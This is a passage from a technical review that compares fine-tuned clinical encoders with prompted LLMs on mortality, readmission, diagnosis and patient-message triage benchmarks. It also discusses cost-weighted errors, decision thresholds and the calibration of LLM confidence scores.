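DeepSeek-R1 leads GatorTron by 2.8 points on the first-day notes, which is too little to establish a winner. The test set has 20 patients who died and 180 who survived. AUROC compares every patient who died with every survivor, so each death accounts for 5 points of the score. If a model ranked one of the patients who died as the lowest risk instead of the highest, that would lower its score by more than DeepSeek-R1's lead.

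By a common approximation, the standard error of each score is about 5 points. Because the models ranked the same patients, the difference between them is more reliable than either score, but its standard error would still be about 3 points even if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. The result is better described as a tie. A tie is still impressive for prompting, because DeepSeek-R1 had no labelled notes, while GatorTron had 8,750 and was pretrained on a collection that included MIMIC-III notes.

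For the discharge summaries, the preprint also gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when few patients die. The figures after ± are standard deviations across 100 bootstrap samples, which Zhu and colleagues drew with replacement from the patients in the test set.

| | Death, AUROC | Death, precision-recall area | Readmission, AUROC | Readmission, precision-recall area |
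|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 91.5 ± 3.4 | 71.4 ± 8.8 | 76.0 ± 4.3 | 59.0 ± 6.9 |
| o3-mini-high, prompted | 97.5 ± 1.0 | 71.7 ± 10.3 | 87.6 ± 3.3 | 75.5 ± 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 97.6 ± 1.1 | 69.6 ± 10.1 | 58.2 ± 6.2 | 56.3 ± 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 97.1 ± 1.1 | 65.2 ± 10.4 | 87.3 ± 3.4 | 78.5 ± 5.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94.0 ± 2.0 | 58.0 ± 10.0 | 75.9 ± 5.5 | 66.4 ± 6.7 |
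| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 88.4 ± 4.1 | 44.3 ± 8.3 | 77.3 ± 4.8 | 66.6 ± 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 89.0 ± 3.9 | 60.9 ± 10.2 | 75.8 ± 4.0 | 58.4 ± 6.7 |

In predicting death, o3-mini-high's AUROC was 6 points higher than GatorTron's, but their areas under the precision-recall curve were almost identical, and GatorTron's was higher than any other prompted LLM's. This area depends mostly on the highest-ranked patients. GatorTron probably ranked most of the patients who died near the top and a few far down, while the LLMs ranked all of them fairly high but mixed with some survivors. GatorTron may be just as good for a team that can review only the few highest-ranked patients.

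The case for prompting is stronger on readmission, where o3-mini-high led by 12 points in AUROC and 16 in area under the precision-recall curve. Each lead is about two standard errors, even if the two models' errors are independent. But if the 17 deaths count as positive cases, part of that lead may come from recognising them. The choice of LLM also matters, since GPT-4o had the same AUROC as GatorTron.

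### Five hundred tokens against eight thousand

Zhu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models at most 512 tokens of each text and the prompted LLMs up to 8,192. GatorTron can read no more than 512 tokens, but they applied the same limit to Clinical-Longformer, which was built for longer notes.

Truncation normally keeps the beginning of a text. For the first-day task, the researchers joined each patient's notes in time order, so an encoder probably saw only the earliest ones and missed any later deterioration. A discharge summary usually begins with the reason for admission and the patient's history, and describes the final condition near the end. The prompted LLMs could often read that ending, but the encoders mostly could not. UCSF-BERT had the same limitation on the breast cancer reports.

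ClinicRealm ran the discharge-summary tests on four LLMs with seven or eight billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B, both prompted and fine-tuned. Fine-tuning gave the higher AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the fine-tuned versions received at most 512 tokens. Some of the differences are tiny, but together they suggest that prompting is not the better way to adapt a given model. ClinicRealm mainly shows that very large prompted LLMs can outperform much smaller fine-tuned models that receive less of the text.

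Splitting a long note into pieces and combining the encoder's results would make the comparison fairer. ClinicRealm did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the LLMs' lead would remain.

### Invented facts in the explanations

Zhu and colleagues asked each LLM to explain its reasoning before giving a probability. Five clinicians then rated explanations from the best LLM for each task, covering both notes and structured records such as laboratory values. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations for predictions of death from discharge summaries averaged 4.30 for accuracy and safety, but those for predictions of readmission averaged only 2.80.

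The clinicians also found that 17 of 60 false positives (patients the LLM wrongly judged to be at high risk) had an explanation that contradicted the record or added something to it, such as an illness the patient did not have. They found no invented facts in the correct predictions. But they could see the true outcome while rating, so they may have looked harder for mistakes when they knew a prediction was wrong.

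Zhu and colleagues write that invented facts are the main driver of false positives, but clinicians found invented facts in only 28% of them. Counting every type of error the clinicians marked, at least 33 of the 60 false positives had none. A doctor who checked the explanation against the record would therefore have had no obvious reason to reject most of these false positives. Zhu and colleagues also attribute missed cases to flawed reasoning, but their sample contained only one.

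The number of false positives is a concern. The sample had 15 true positives, 24 true negatives, 60 false positives and one false negative. If the sample was random, as the methods section states, the LLMs flagged 60 of the 84 patients who did not have the outcome, and only one in five flagged patients had it. The 100 may count some patients more than once, because five clinicians rated 20 cases each and the study could measure their agreement only if some of them rated the same cases. Half the sample came from structured records, on which the LLMs did worse.

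A model can have a high AUROC and still raise this many false alarms, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. If a model gives every survivor a 0.6 probability of death and every patient who dies 0.9, its AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags everyone. Calibration measures whether the probabilities themselves are accurate.

Invented facts are also common in summaries. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026), LLMs summarised how ill emergency patients were, as a first step towards predicting whether they would return and need admission. About 24% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% of those by the much smaller Qwen3-8B contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support, most often a medical condition. In practice, a doctor might copy such a condition into the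 patient's notes, where it could mislead other staff long after the prediction was relevant.

In ClinicRealm, fully trained models still generally outperformed prompted LLMs on structured data, as *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, by Brown, Yan and colleagues, had found for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Liu and colleagues gave LLMs both notes and structured data. At one hospital, the LLMs had a small advantage over models trained on structured data, but at another they had none.

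### Fairness and missing answers

Zhu and colleagues compared ClinicRealm's predictions across age, gender and race using two measures. Disparate impact is the share of one group that a model flags divided by the share of another, and equal opportunity compares the model's recall between groups. By these measures, zero-shot LLMs were generally fairer than many conventional models, but fine-tuning a language model sometimes increased the differences between groups.

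This is weak evidence that prompting is fairer, because the test sets contain so few deaths. If four of the 20 patients who died belonged to one ethnic group, missing one of those deaths would lower that group's recall by 25 percentage points. A model that flags nearly everyone also does well on both measures, because every group then has a high flag rate and high recall. This may partly explain the result, given the false positives in the clinicians' sample.

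GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost always gave a usable prediction, but smaller models failed more often. Some wrote such long explanations that the reply was cut off before the answer. Zhu and colleagues replaced each missing prediction with a probability of 0.5. They describe this as a neutral value that penalises the model, but it can raise or lower AUROC. If a model gives most patients a probability of 0.1, a patient with a missing answer ranks near the top, which raises AUROC if that patient died and lowers it otherwise.

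The published results for prompting also leave out the models that failed most, including BioGPT and Meditron, both trained on medical text. As in the benchmark of biomedical abstracts, the researchers corrected small formatting errors by hand, which hides some failures.

### Predicting diagnoses from admission notes

Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2025; conference version at EACL, March 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *CliniBench*. They used MIMIC-IV to test whether models could predict a patient's discharge diagnoses from the information available at admission. They fine-tuned three encoders and prompted 12 open LLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

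The labels are ICD codes shortened to three characters, which leaves between 1,038 and 1,616 codes depending on the part of the dataset. Patients have 10 to 18 of these codes on average. Every model had to make 20 predictions per patient. The table gives results for the hospital-wide notes as percentages. The second column shows how often the patient's main diagnosis was among the 20 predictions.

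| | Main diagnosis found | Macro recall | Macro precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS, fine-tuned | 80.9 | 30.5 | 22.7 | 18.5 |
| BioMedBERT, fine-tuned | 78.2 | 30.7 | 19.9 | 14.6 |
| M2-BERT, fine-tuned | 60.8 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-72B, no examples | 51.6 | 27.2 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2-72B, five similar patients | 53.0 | 25.3 | 15.8 | 17.6 |

All three encoders found the main diagnosis more often than any LLM. GatorTronS led Qwen2-72B by almost 30 points, which cannot be chance with tens of thousands of test notes. But the abstract's claim that encoders "consistently outperform" LLMs is too strong. M2-BERT had a lower macro-F1 than all 12 LLMs prompted without examples, and Qwen2-72B with five examples beat BioMedBERT. Adjusting GatorTronS's threshold for each code raised its macro-F1 to 26.0, well above every LLM, but reduced how often it found the main diagnosis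 to 65.2%.

M2-BERT accepts much longer texts than the other two encoders, but a longer input does not guarantee better predictions. It is also the smallest of the three, with 80 million parameters.

LLMs had higher recall than the encoders on rare codes. In the ICD-10 part of the hospital-wide data, the rarest third of codes had at most ten training notes each. As with GPT-4 on the breast cancer reports, a prompted LLM can identify a disease for which an encoder has hardly any training examples.

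### Similar patients as examples

Giving the LLM notes and diagnoses from similar past patients helped mostly by improving precision. The best method for finding these patients was BM25, which scores notes by the words they share and gives more weight to rare words. Five patients chosen this way raised Qwen2-72B's precision from 11.1% to 15.8% but lowered its recall slightly. Five random patients reduced the share of main diagnoses found from 51.6% with no examples to 41.6%.

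Grundmann and colleagues also tried an ideal version of retrieval that chose past patients whose diagnosis codes were most like the new patient's. Hospitals could not do this in practice because it requires knowing the new patient's diagnoses in advance. Even with this ideal retrieval, Qwen2-72B found the main diagnosis in only 62.6% of cases, so better retrieval alone is unlikely to make it as accurate as GatorTronS.

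CliniBench's notes may contain some leakage too. These "admission notes" consist of sections taken from discharge summaries, such as the chief complaint and family history. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022) describes this method for an earlier dataset, on which CliniBench's method is based. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis may let it influence which parts of the history to include. Both kinds of model read the same sections, but fine-tuning gives an encoder more chance to learn such patterns. Both might do worse on real admission notes.

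### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. CliniBench's LLMs date from 2024, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, whereas ClinicRealm's best results came from o3-mini-high, GPT-5 and DeepSeek models with 671 billion. In ClinicRealm too, smaller LLMs often scored below GatorTron. All four prompted LLMs with seven or eight billion parameters did so when predicting death from discharge summaries, although the smaller Gemma 3 scored above it. Stronger LLMs might therefore do much better on CliniBench. Grundmann and colleagues left out commercial models because of MIMIC's data agreement, but a hospital or university could run DeepSeek on its own computers.

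The number of possible labels matters too. An LLM can use general medical knowledge about which conditions are dangerous to rank patients by their risk of death. Predicting discharge codes also requires knowledge of which conditions the hospital's coders tend to record. CliniBench's prompts did not list the codes. An encoder can learn the coders' habits from as many as 119,025 training notes. It can also learn how common each code is, and so include high blood pressure for an older patient even if the note contains little sign of it. The fine-tuned model in Essen had a similar advantage on surcharges.

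The output format puts the LLMs at a further disadvantage. An encoder scores every code, so its top 20 are always 20 different codes. An LLM had to write 20 short descriptions, which a program matched to the codes with the most similar wording. The program then removed duplicates, so "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma" could take two of the 20 places but yield one code. All 12 LLMs averaged fewer than 20 codes. Repetition was especially common when the prompt included examples, and it appeared in 75% of the poor five-example predictions that the researchers examined. Some LLMs also listed procedures instead of diagnoses, or filled the list with placeholders such as "diagnosis 1". These problems could not occur in ClinicRealm, which asked for only one probability per patient.

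Truncation harmed the encoders less in CliniBench, where notes averaged 625 to 688 tokens. An encoder limited to 512 tokens could process about 74% to 82% of an average-length note, probably a much larger share than in ClinicRealm.

More tests would show which of these differences matters most. Researchers could run a strong LLM on CliniBench and have it choose from perhaps 50 candidate codes proposed by an encoder, which would remove duplicates and matching errors. On ClinicRealm's first-day notes, they could split the whole text into pieces for an encoder and test both kinds of model on several thousand patients instead of 200.

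## Sorting patients' online questions by urgency

People who write to a clinic or a medical website describe their own symptoms, often without saying how long they have lasted or how bad they are, whereas doctors wrote the hospital notes in ClinicRealm and CliniBench after examining the patient. Triage means deciding how soon each person needs care. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) compared six prompted LLMs with trained classifiers on this task. The best LLM had a macro-F1 of 0.475 and the best trained classifier 0.378, but another LLM had labelled the training data. The prompted models got only about half of the messages right.

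### How the messages got their labels

The messages come from HealthCareMagic-100K, a public set of 112,165 exchanges between patients and doctors. The four labels are self-care, schedule a visit (within days or weeks), urgent review (a clinician should respond within 24 to 48 hours) and emergency. Because emergencies are rare, Zhou and Li selected 1,040 messages by searching for phrases that suggest one, such as "chest pain" in the patient's message and "call 911" in the doctor's reply. The classifiers received only the patient's message.

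Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all 1,040 messages using a written guideline. Two researchers then reviewed the 300 test messages and the 40 set aside as possible prompt examples. They changed 114 of the 300 test labels (38%), and Cohen's kappa between Sonnet's labels and the final ones was only 0.35. The other 700 messages formed the training set, with Sonnet's labels left uncorrected.

| | Training set (Sonnet's labels) | Test set (corrected labels) |
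|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Schedule a visit | 30.6% | 31.0% |
| Urgent review | 27.4% | 12.3% |
| Emergency | 13.0% | 8.7% |

Both sets came from the same pool, so Sonnet probably ranked many messages higher than the researchers did, and the trained classifiers would have learned to do the same. This makes the study a poor test of what fine-tuning can achieve with good labels. For comparison, Kaiser Permanente introduced a message classifier in Northern California in 2022 that was trained on about 20,000 messages, which triage nurses and physicians helped to label.

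A fine-tuned model can outscore a prompted one when its training and test labels come from the same source. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a small encoder) reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 when classifying the urgency of messages to a clinic, while zero-shot Qwen reached 0.295. The test messages were synthetic, like the training messages, so DistilBERT's score on real messages could be much lower.

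### Scores on 300 messages

The simplest classifiers used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. Zhou and Li trained each classifier on all 700 messages and again on a balanced set with 91 messages per label. The table shows the two best results for finding emergencies among the trained classifiers in the main comparison, and the result of the best prompt for each of four LLMs. The last two columns are calculated from the recall and F1 that Zhou and Li report.

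| | Macro-F1 | Emergency F1 | Emergencies found (of 26) | Messages labelled emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, all 700 messages | 0.378 | 0.264 | 7 | 27 |
| TF-IDF, balanced set | 0.321 | 0.304 | 17 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 examples | 0.475 | 0.557 | 17 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 examples | 0.464 | 0.379 | 11 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B, 4 examples | 0.444 | 0.417 | 15 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 12 examples | 0.404 | 0.451 | 16 | 45 |

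The LLMs' lead over BioBERT is uncertain. Only Llama classified significantly more messages correctly than BioBERT (p = 0.042), and one such result among the ten comparisons that Zhou and Li ran could easily be chance. The LLMs had the advantage of a prompt containing definitions and rules from the annotation guideline, which BioBERT had to infer from Sonnet's labels. BioBERT also read only the first 256 tokens of each message. Claude Haiku may have had a further advantage because another Claude model produced the first version of the test labels.

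Llama labelled 152 messages correctly and Haiku 142. A program that always answered "self-care" would get 144 right, but it would miss every emergency and have a macro-F1 of only 0.16.

### What the examples changed

| Macro-F1 | No examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
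| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |

Four of the six models did slightly worse with four examples, one for each label, than with none. The drops were at most 0.03, which is small for a test of this size. Every model did better with twelve examples than with none, although Qwen did best with four.

Some of the examples in the prompts may have confused the models. One labelled "emergency" describes a man already in a medically induced coma, although the guideline classes questions about the prognosis of a relative in hospital as self-care or informational. Another, labelled "urgent review", describes someone with three past heart attacks who becomes breathless and tight-chested when lying down. A cautious doctor might well call that an emergency. Zhou and Li chose examples that they considered clear, so the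 examples also gave little help with borderline cases. No model in the first table had an F1 above 0.341 on urgent review.

### Messages ranked too low and too high

Under-triage means ranking a message as less urgent than its reference label, and over-triage means ranking it as more urgent. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes the risks as asymmetric, because under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases the use of health services.

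Zhou and Li report rates instead of full confusion tables, but the counts can be calculated from their figures. GPT-4o-mini labelled 122 messages correctly, rated the urgency of 16 too low and rated 162 too high. BioBERT labelled 129 correctly, rated 41 too low and rated 130 too high. GPT-4o-mini was right slightly less often than BioBERT but made less than half as many under-triage errors, which are the more dangerous kind. Of its 16 under-triage errors, ten were emergencies that it labelled "urgent review", one was an urgent message, and five were messages that needed a routine visit.

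Recall also doesn't measure how much a model underrates the emergencies it misses. Claude Haiku and the balanced TF-IDF classifier each found 17 of the 26 emergencies. Haiku labelled the other nine "urgent review". The TF-IDF classifier labelled seven of its nine misses "schedule a visit" or "self-care", which Zhou and Li count as severe under-triage.

None of the four LLMs in the first table made a severe error of this kind on an emergency. Zhou and Li give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0 for that rate, but only because their bootstrap method resamples the same 26 emergencies, on which the models made no severe errors. A model that made severe errors on 11% of emergencies would still make none in a sample of 26 about one time in 20. An error of one level can also be deadly, since a patient having a stroke cannot wait 24 hours for a reply.

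Other tests have given conflicting results on whether LLMs err on the safe side. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three LLMs recognised every urgent case among written scenarios about cancer treatment, and when they misjudged milder complaints, they often rated them as too urgent. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese scenarios, an LLM repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for dangerous symptoms.

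### Larger models and physicians' labels

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with better labels. It combined five public datasets under four similar levels of urgency. Twenty emergency physicians labelled most of the cases, with five physicians labelling each one. The table shows results for four of the 12 models on the 527 cases with one clear answer. For the last column, each model wrote a free-text reply to the patient, and GPT-4.1 judged how much urgency the reply conveyed.

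| | Right | Too high | Too low | Too low, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 28.8% | 8.2% | 25.2% |

Haiku was the best LLM in Zhou and Li's study, but Opus was right 22 percentage points more often, so the study is weak evidence of how well the strongest models perform. In Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a later benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of 20 models. Llama 3.1 8B, which came second in Zhou and Li's study, scored worse than a policy of escalating every patient.

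Every model in AcuityBench under-triaged more when it wrote a normal reply than when it assigned an urgency label. In emergencies, a common failure was to suggest calling a doctor first and mention the emergency department only later. A hospital that tests a model's labels therefore cannot assume the same model will give patients equally urgent advice in a chat.

The physicians disagreed substantially on 217 of the 667 cases they rated and kept. Zhou and Li's two researchers probably faced many similar cases, and no clinician settled them. Some answers counted as errors in that study may therefore be defensible.

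### Putting a cost on each error

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are urgent. Classifier A finds 90 of them and raises 50 false alarms. Classifier B finds 60 and raises no false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.75, although A misses 10 urgent messages and B misses 40.

F1 cannot distinguish A from B because it counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. Expected cost gives each error its own weight. If a share π of messages is urgent, the expected cost per message is

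C = c_miss × π × (1 − sensitivity) + c_alarm × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

If a missed urgent message has a weight of 20 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, the weighted error total for all 10,000 messages is 250 for A (20 × 10 + 50) and 800 for B (20 × 40). A has the lower total whenever a miss is weighted more than about 1.7 times as heavily as a false alarm. The weight of 20 is only an illustration, and clinicians and patients have to choose the actual weight. With four labels, they would need a weight for each kind of mistake.

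The same weights determine the decision threshold, the probability above which a classifier should flag a message. If a message has probability p of being urgent, the expected penalty is 20p for ignoring it and 1 − p for flagging it. Flagging has the lower expected penalty when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if both errors had the same weight.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use ovarian tumours as an example. Performing advanced surgery when the probability of cancer is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. The paper also shows that F1 can be misleading, since a cancer model's F1 at the 10% threshold got worse when they adjusted the model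 to make its probabilities more accurate.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

If 100 of 10,000 messages are urgent, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% catches 90, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of reports that describe a clot.

The classifier may still be worth using. With the same weights, its errors add up to 695, compared with 2,000 for flagging nothing and 9,900 for flagging everything. It beats flagging nothing if a miss counts more than 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. But this assumes that staff keep reading the alerts carefully when about five in six are wrong.

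The table shows how the same classifier would perform with different shares of urgent messages.

| Urgent messages | Alerts per 10,000 messages | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% |

Published precision can be a poor guide to a setting where a different share of patients is urgent. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, 94% of the patients Gemini 2.5 Flash called urgent were urgent, but so were 72% of all patients in the study's Korean emergency departments. The model's specificity was 88.9%, and its accuracy of 73.8% implies a sensitivity of about 68%. If only 3% of patients were urgent, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 16% of the patients it called urgent would be urgent.

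About 3% of patients' online messages may be urgent. In *An Internet-Based Patient-Provider Communication System*, a 2005 trial, 2 of 76 clinical messages sent online were urgent, compared with 37 of 110 phone messages. The sample is old and small, so a clinic would need to measure its own rate.

### Training on balanced examples

Balancing the training set can make a classifier predict emergencies too often. In Zhou and Li's balanced set, 25% of messages were emergencies. The TF-IDF classifier trained on it labelled 29% of the test messages as emergencies, although only 8.7% were. Its emergency F1 rose from 0.071 to 0.304, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.348 to 0.321. BioBERT got worse on both measures. The balanced set was about half the size of the original, so the change in proportions may not be the only cause of these differences.

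A team can correct a classifier's probabilities if it knows the real share of emergencies. To get the corrected odds, it multiplies the classifier's odds, p/(1 − p), by the real odds of an emergency and divides by the odds in the training set. Suppose half of the training messages were emergencies, compared with 1% in practice. A score of 50% then means a real probability of 1%, and 90% means about 8%. Applying the 4.8% threshold would mean flagging messages that score above 83%. The correction works only if the scores were accurate on the training mix and emergencies look the same in training and in practice.

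An LLM that returns only a label has no score to correct, so users have to change its behaviour through the prompt. Zhou and Li prompted the models to choose the more urgent of two adjacent labels when in doubt, which may explain some of the over-triage.

The test set also contained a higher share of emergencies than an ordinary inbox. Of Claude Haiku's 35 emergency alerts, 17 (49%) were correct. If emergencies made up 1% of 10,000 messages and its error rates stayed the same, it would find 65 of the 100 emergencies and raise about 650 false alarms, so only 9% of its alerts would be correct. That figure could be higher in practice, because Zhou and Li's keywords also selected non-emergencies that sound alarming.

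Ranking avoids some of these problems. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes models that compare messages two at a time and sort the inbox, so staff can start with the most urgent message without setting a threshold. But a less urgent message could stay at the bottom as new ones arrive, so a clinic would also need a limit on waiting time.

### Labels and patient outcomes

Zhou and Li measured agreement with labels that people assigned from the text alone, and did not check what happened to the patients. If someone whose chest tightness the researchers labelled "urgent review" had a heart attack that night, a model that correctly answered "emergency" would have been marked wrong. The study also cannot show whether staff would act on an alert or patients would follow the advice.

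According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, a tool in use at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group flagged high-priority messages with 81% accuracy, and providers responded nearly 17 hours sooner. Faster replies probably help some patients, but response time does not measure harm. A trial would need to count delayed treatment, deaths and unnecessary emergency visits, and include a very large number of messages because emergencies are rare.

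## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

The 4.8% threshold for flagging urgent messages works only if about one in 21 messages with that score is urgent. Confidence scores also determine which labels a person checks. If a hospital accepts every label with a confidence above 95% and sends the rest to staff, nobody will check a wrong label with a confidence of 99%. The confidence that an LLM states in words is often a poor guide to whether its label is correct, and most methods for correcting a score need labelled texts.

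### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. A program sorts the labels into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more labels:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model assigns 100 labels with 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 65% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the labels, so the ECE is 0.10.

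The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. In this example it is 0.21. Lowering the two confidences to 80% and 60% would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.20. It would stay well above zero because the 20 wrong labels among the first 100 would still have the same confidence as the 80 right ones.

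A model can rank its labels perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as in the earlier example of death risks. If it gets half its labels right, and gives every right label a confidence of 99% and every wrong one 90%, its ECE is very high, at 0.455, but staff could find every error by checking the labels at 90%. If a model instead gives every label 80% and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero, but staff can't use its scores to choose which labels to check.

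Small test sets make expected calibration error unreliable. If labels in a bin are right 80% of the time, the accuracy measured on a sample of 20 will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average through chance alone. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore appear to have a substantial calibration error.

### Four sources of a confidence score

A fine-tuned classifier gives each label a probability through its softmax or sigmoid layer. An LLM computes probabilities for tokens. If the answer has to be "true" or "false", a program can read the probability of each of those tokens. For longer answers, it has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used the geometric mean, which drops sharply if one token has a low probability. For token probabilities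 of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

A user can also ask an LLM to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies are "present", the confidence score is 80%. Asking repeatedly costs more and cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

A hospital that runs an LLM on its own computers can use any of these methods. A closed commercial service may return only text, which rules out methods that need token probabilities. Some closed services provide these probabilities, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4.1 in Shrestha and Kim's study.

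Stated confidence tends to be high whether or not the answer is right. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, LLMs' stated confidence is usually between 80 and 100, and often a multiple of 5. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three models explained radiology reports to patients. Stated confidence was at least 8 out of 10 for most of each model's safety-critical errors, from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

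*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with X-ray images of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. The stated confidence scores of all three LLMs in the study separated fractures from normal wrists no better than chance. Most of their labels did no better, so the models had little basis for confidence on this task.

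Few studies compare these scores on the same task. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) compares them for a small version of MedGemma that wrote reports from chest X-rays. The ECE was 0.64 for stated confidence, 0.53 for token probabilities and 0.44 for agreement between repeated reports. The researchers then trained the model on 3,000 samples, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the quality of its report. This lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.11, so stated confidence can be useful after training. Writing a report is harder than choosing a label, so a classifier's ECE may be quite different.

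### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a classifier whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. It divides the scores that enter the softmax function by a number T, the temperature. In the earlier effusion example, scores of 0.5 for absent, 2.0 for uncertain and 1.0 for present gave probabilities of 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29. "Uncertain" is still the most probable label, but the model's confidence in it is lower. A T below 1 would raise the model's confidence.

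Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled texts that the model did not see in training. Labelling these texts takes back some of the work that few-shot prompting saves. Because T is a single number, a team can estimate it on the same validation set it used to choose its prompt. But the chosen prompt probably did slightly better on those texts than it will on new ones, so the adjusted confidence may still be a little too high.

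If a service returns only stated confidence, a team can replace each number with the share of labels with that number that were correct. This would not have helped with Gemini's confidence scores for wrist X-rays, because almost every 90 would have become the same lower number, and staff would still not know which images to check.

### Comparing a case with simulated patients

In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to get calibrated probabilities without labelled data. They had an LLM describe imaginary patients with each possible diagnosis, rather than asking it for the diagnosis, and measured which descriptions most resembled the real case.

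The main version of the method, M-SMC, starts with a set of guessed diagnoses, either spread evenly or weighted towards those a clinician considers likely. For each guess, the LLM writes a description of a patient with that diagnosis. An embedding model turns this description and the real patient's description into vectors, and a program calculates the distance between them as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The program keeps the guesses whose distance is within a set limit, draws a new set from them, and repeats the process with a stricter limit. The probability of each diagnosis is its weighted share of the final guesses. For example, if all guesses have equal weight and 85 of 100 end up on one diagnosis, its probability is 85%.

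A faster version, ABI, trains a small neural network to predict the result of a similar simulation. It takes about 0.15 seconds per case, compared with 15 to 25 seconds for a full simulation.

The researchers tested six open LLMs with seven or eight billion parameters on three datasets. OLB-300 has 300 artificial descriptions of three mouth conditions, and an oral pathologist reviewed the descriptions. MultiCaRe has published case reports in seven diagnostic classes, and Symptom-to-Diagnosis has short symptom descriptions in six. The table gives averages over the six LLMs for the 669 MultiCaRe cases. The AUROC is for detecting wrong labels, and the last column shows the error rate after setting aside the 20% of cases with the least certain labels.

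| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors | Error rate on the other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 46.4% | 0.333 | 0.760 | 47.9% |
| Stated confidence | 53.6% | 0.157 | 0.695 | 40.1% |
| Agreement across eight prompts | 52.0% | 0.213 | 0.694 | 42.5% |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 76.7% | 0.187 | 0.584 | 21.1% |
| Simulated patients (M-SMC) | 96.0% | 0.032 | 0.923 | 0.6% |
| Fast version (ABI) | 97.5% | 0.278 | 0.883 | 1.0% |

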